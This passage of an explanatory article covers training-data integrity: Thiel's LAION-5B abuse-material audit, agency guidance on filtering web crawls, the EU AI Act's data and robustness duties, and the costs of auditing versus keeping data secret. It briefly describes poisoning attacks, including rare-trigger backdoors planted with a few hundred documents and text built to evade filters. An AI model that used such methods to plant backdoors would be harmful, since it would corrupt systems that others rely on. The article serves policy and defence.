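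The same year, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked whether LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION-5B, a successor to LAION-400M, listed about 5.8 billion images with captions, and developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Since such images are illegal to possess, Thiel had to search without viewing them. He picked out entries that LAION had already scored as likely to be unsafe, then had their addresses checked with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with hashes of known abuse material. PhotoDNA's hashes, unlike those of SHA-256, stay nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly edits an image. Child protection organisations helped confirm the results.

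Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Roughly one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, too few for a random inspection to find. Thiel called the count a significant undercount because many links had stopped working, hash lists cover only images that investigators already know about, and the safety scores were sometimes wrong.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after using hash lists from child protection groups to find and remove 2,236 suspected links. Neither step affected copies that people had already downloaded or models they had already trained on the data.

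The crawler had accurately recorded what was on the web, and nobody had poisoned LAION-5B. File hashes would have confirmed that every image was unchanged. Thiel found the problem by comparing the images with an independent list of forbidden ones. No comparable list exists for poisoned text, and an attacker could evade one by writing new text.

### Official advice

The agencies behind the 2025 data-security guidance recommend most of the controls in the provider's pipeline. They also advise companies to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of *known* compromised data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages organisations, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, to review the guidance. The guidance is not legally binding.

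A web crawl has no trusted curators and no original version from which to take a hash, and in their guidance the agencies call filtering it a "best-effort endeavor". They recommend trusting only material that appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They also advise organisations that can't check their data properly not to use web crawls for now. The first recommendation may not stop the Pravda network, which publishes the same claims on 150 sites. It would also remove facts that only one or two sites report.

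The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. This probably works against an attempt to shift a model's general preferences, but it would be a weak defence against a backdoor with a rare trigger. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor however much clean text they added.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers and security staff a common vocabulary and describes ways of limiting each kind of attack. National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* notes that the taxonomy also addresses people who evaluate and govern AI systems. NIST calls the guidance voluntary, and the G7's list for bills of materials is also a recommendation, but a customer can make any of these documents binding by writing it into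 a contract.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does create legal duties, and its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is meant for a listed purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, or if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Articles 10 and 15 would therefore apply to a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, but not to the mail provider's spam filter, which meets neither condition.

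Article 10 requires the company to have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning its training, validation and test data. These practices must cover where the data came from, and the company must also look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors", so a company could comply even if its data contain some mistakes. The summary above the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page states that the data must be free of errors, without that qualification, but the summary isn't legally binding.

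Unlike Article 10, Article 15 mentions poisoning. Its text before the July 2026 amendments, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must declare its system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, it must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. If the system keeps learning after its release, the company must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

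Neither article prescribes hashes, signatures or a sealed test set. Words such as "appropriate" leave the details to technical standards. A company would probably not be in breach merely because an attacker planted a backdoor that no available method could find. A company that had kept no record of where its data came from would be in a much weaker position.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons were that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

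A system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Companies can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by satisfying the matching requirements of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products.

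General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, come under a separate chapter that the postponement did not affect. For the most powerful of them, those with "systemic risk", *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points to Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it. Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. In its template for this summary, the Commission asks large companies to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. An outsider could check this list for a known propaganda site but could not use it to find 250 planted documents.

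### Cost and secrecy

Detecting changes to data costs far less than judging whether the data were sound in the first place. A single processor core hashing one gigabyte per second could process a training set of 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text, in about 17 hours. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need around 85,000 years. Companies therefore have a financial reason to choose change detection, which misses poison planted before collection, and a law that requires only "appropriate" measures may not change that.

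Developers also have reasons to keep their data secret. Hatta explains that training sets may contain personal information or copyrighted work, and that some laws let a developer copy web pages for analysis but not pass them on. Competitors could copy a good dataset. Publishing the exact filters would help attackers write text that passes them, as Koh and colleagues showed with attacks designed to evade common filters.

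Secrecy also prevents checks like Thiel's, which was possible only because LAION had published its list. A company that privately crawled the same web pages could have had the same links in its data without any outsider knowing. But the objection to full publication is strong in this case, because anyone could also search the public list to find illegal images.

The highest tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files, but Hatta notes that somebody who rebuilds a model from all of these may still get different weights. The critics of the Open Source Initiative's definition, which accepts a description in place of the data, still have a point, because an auditor needs the original data to search for a planted document.

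Confidential access is a compromise between publishing training data and keeping it secret. The AI Act lets the authorities that supervise high-risk systems examine the training, validation and test data when necessary, without making the data public. A developer could also let accredited researchers search its data on the developer's computers, or compare its files with lists of known bad material as LAION did, which reveals only the matches. These arrangements protect secrets, but the public has to trust that the inspectors are competent and thorough. They also limit the number of people searching. Thiel was not a regulator, and neither he nor the researchers who bought expired domains to test how easily someone could poison LAION's data had any special right to inspect it.
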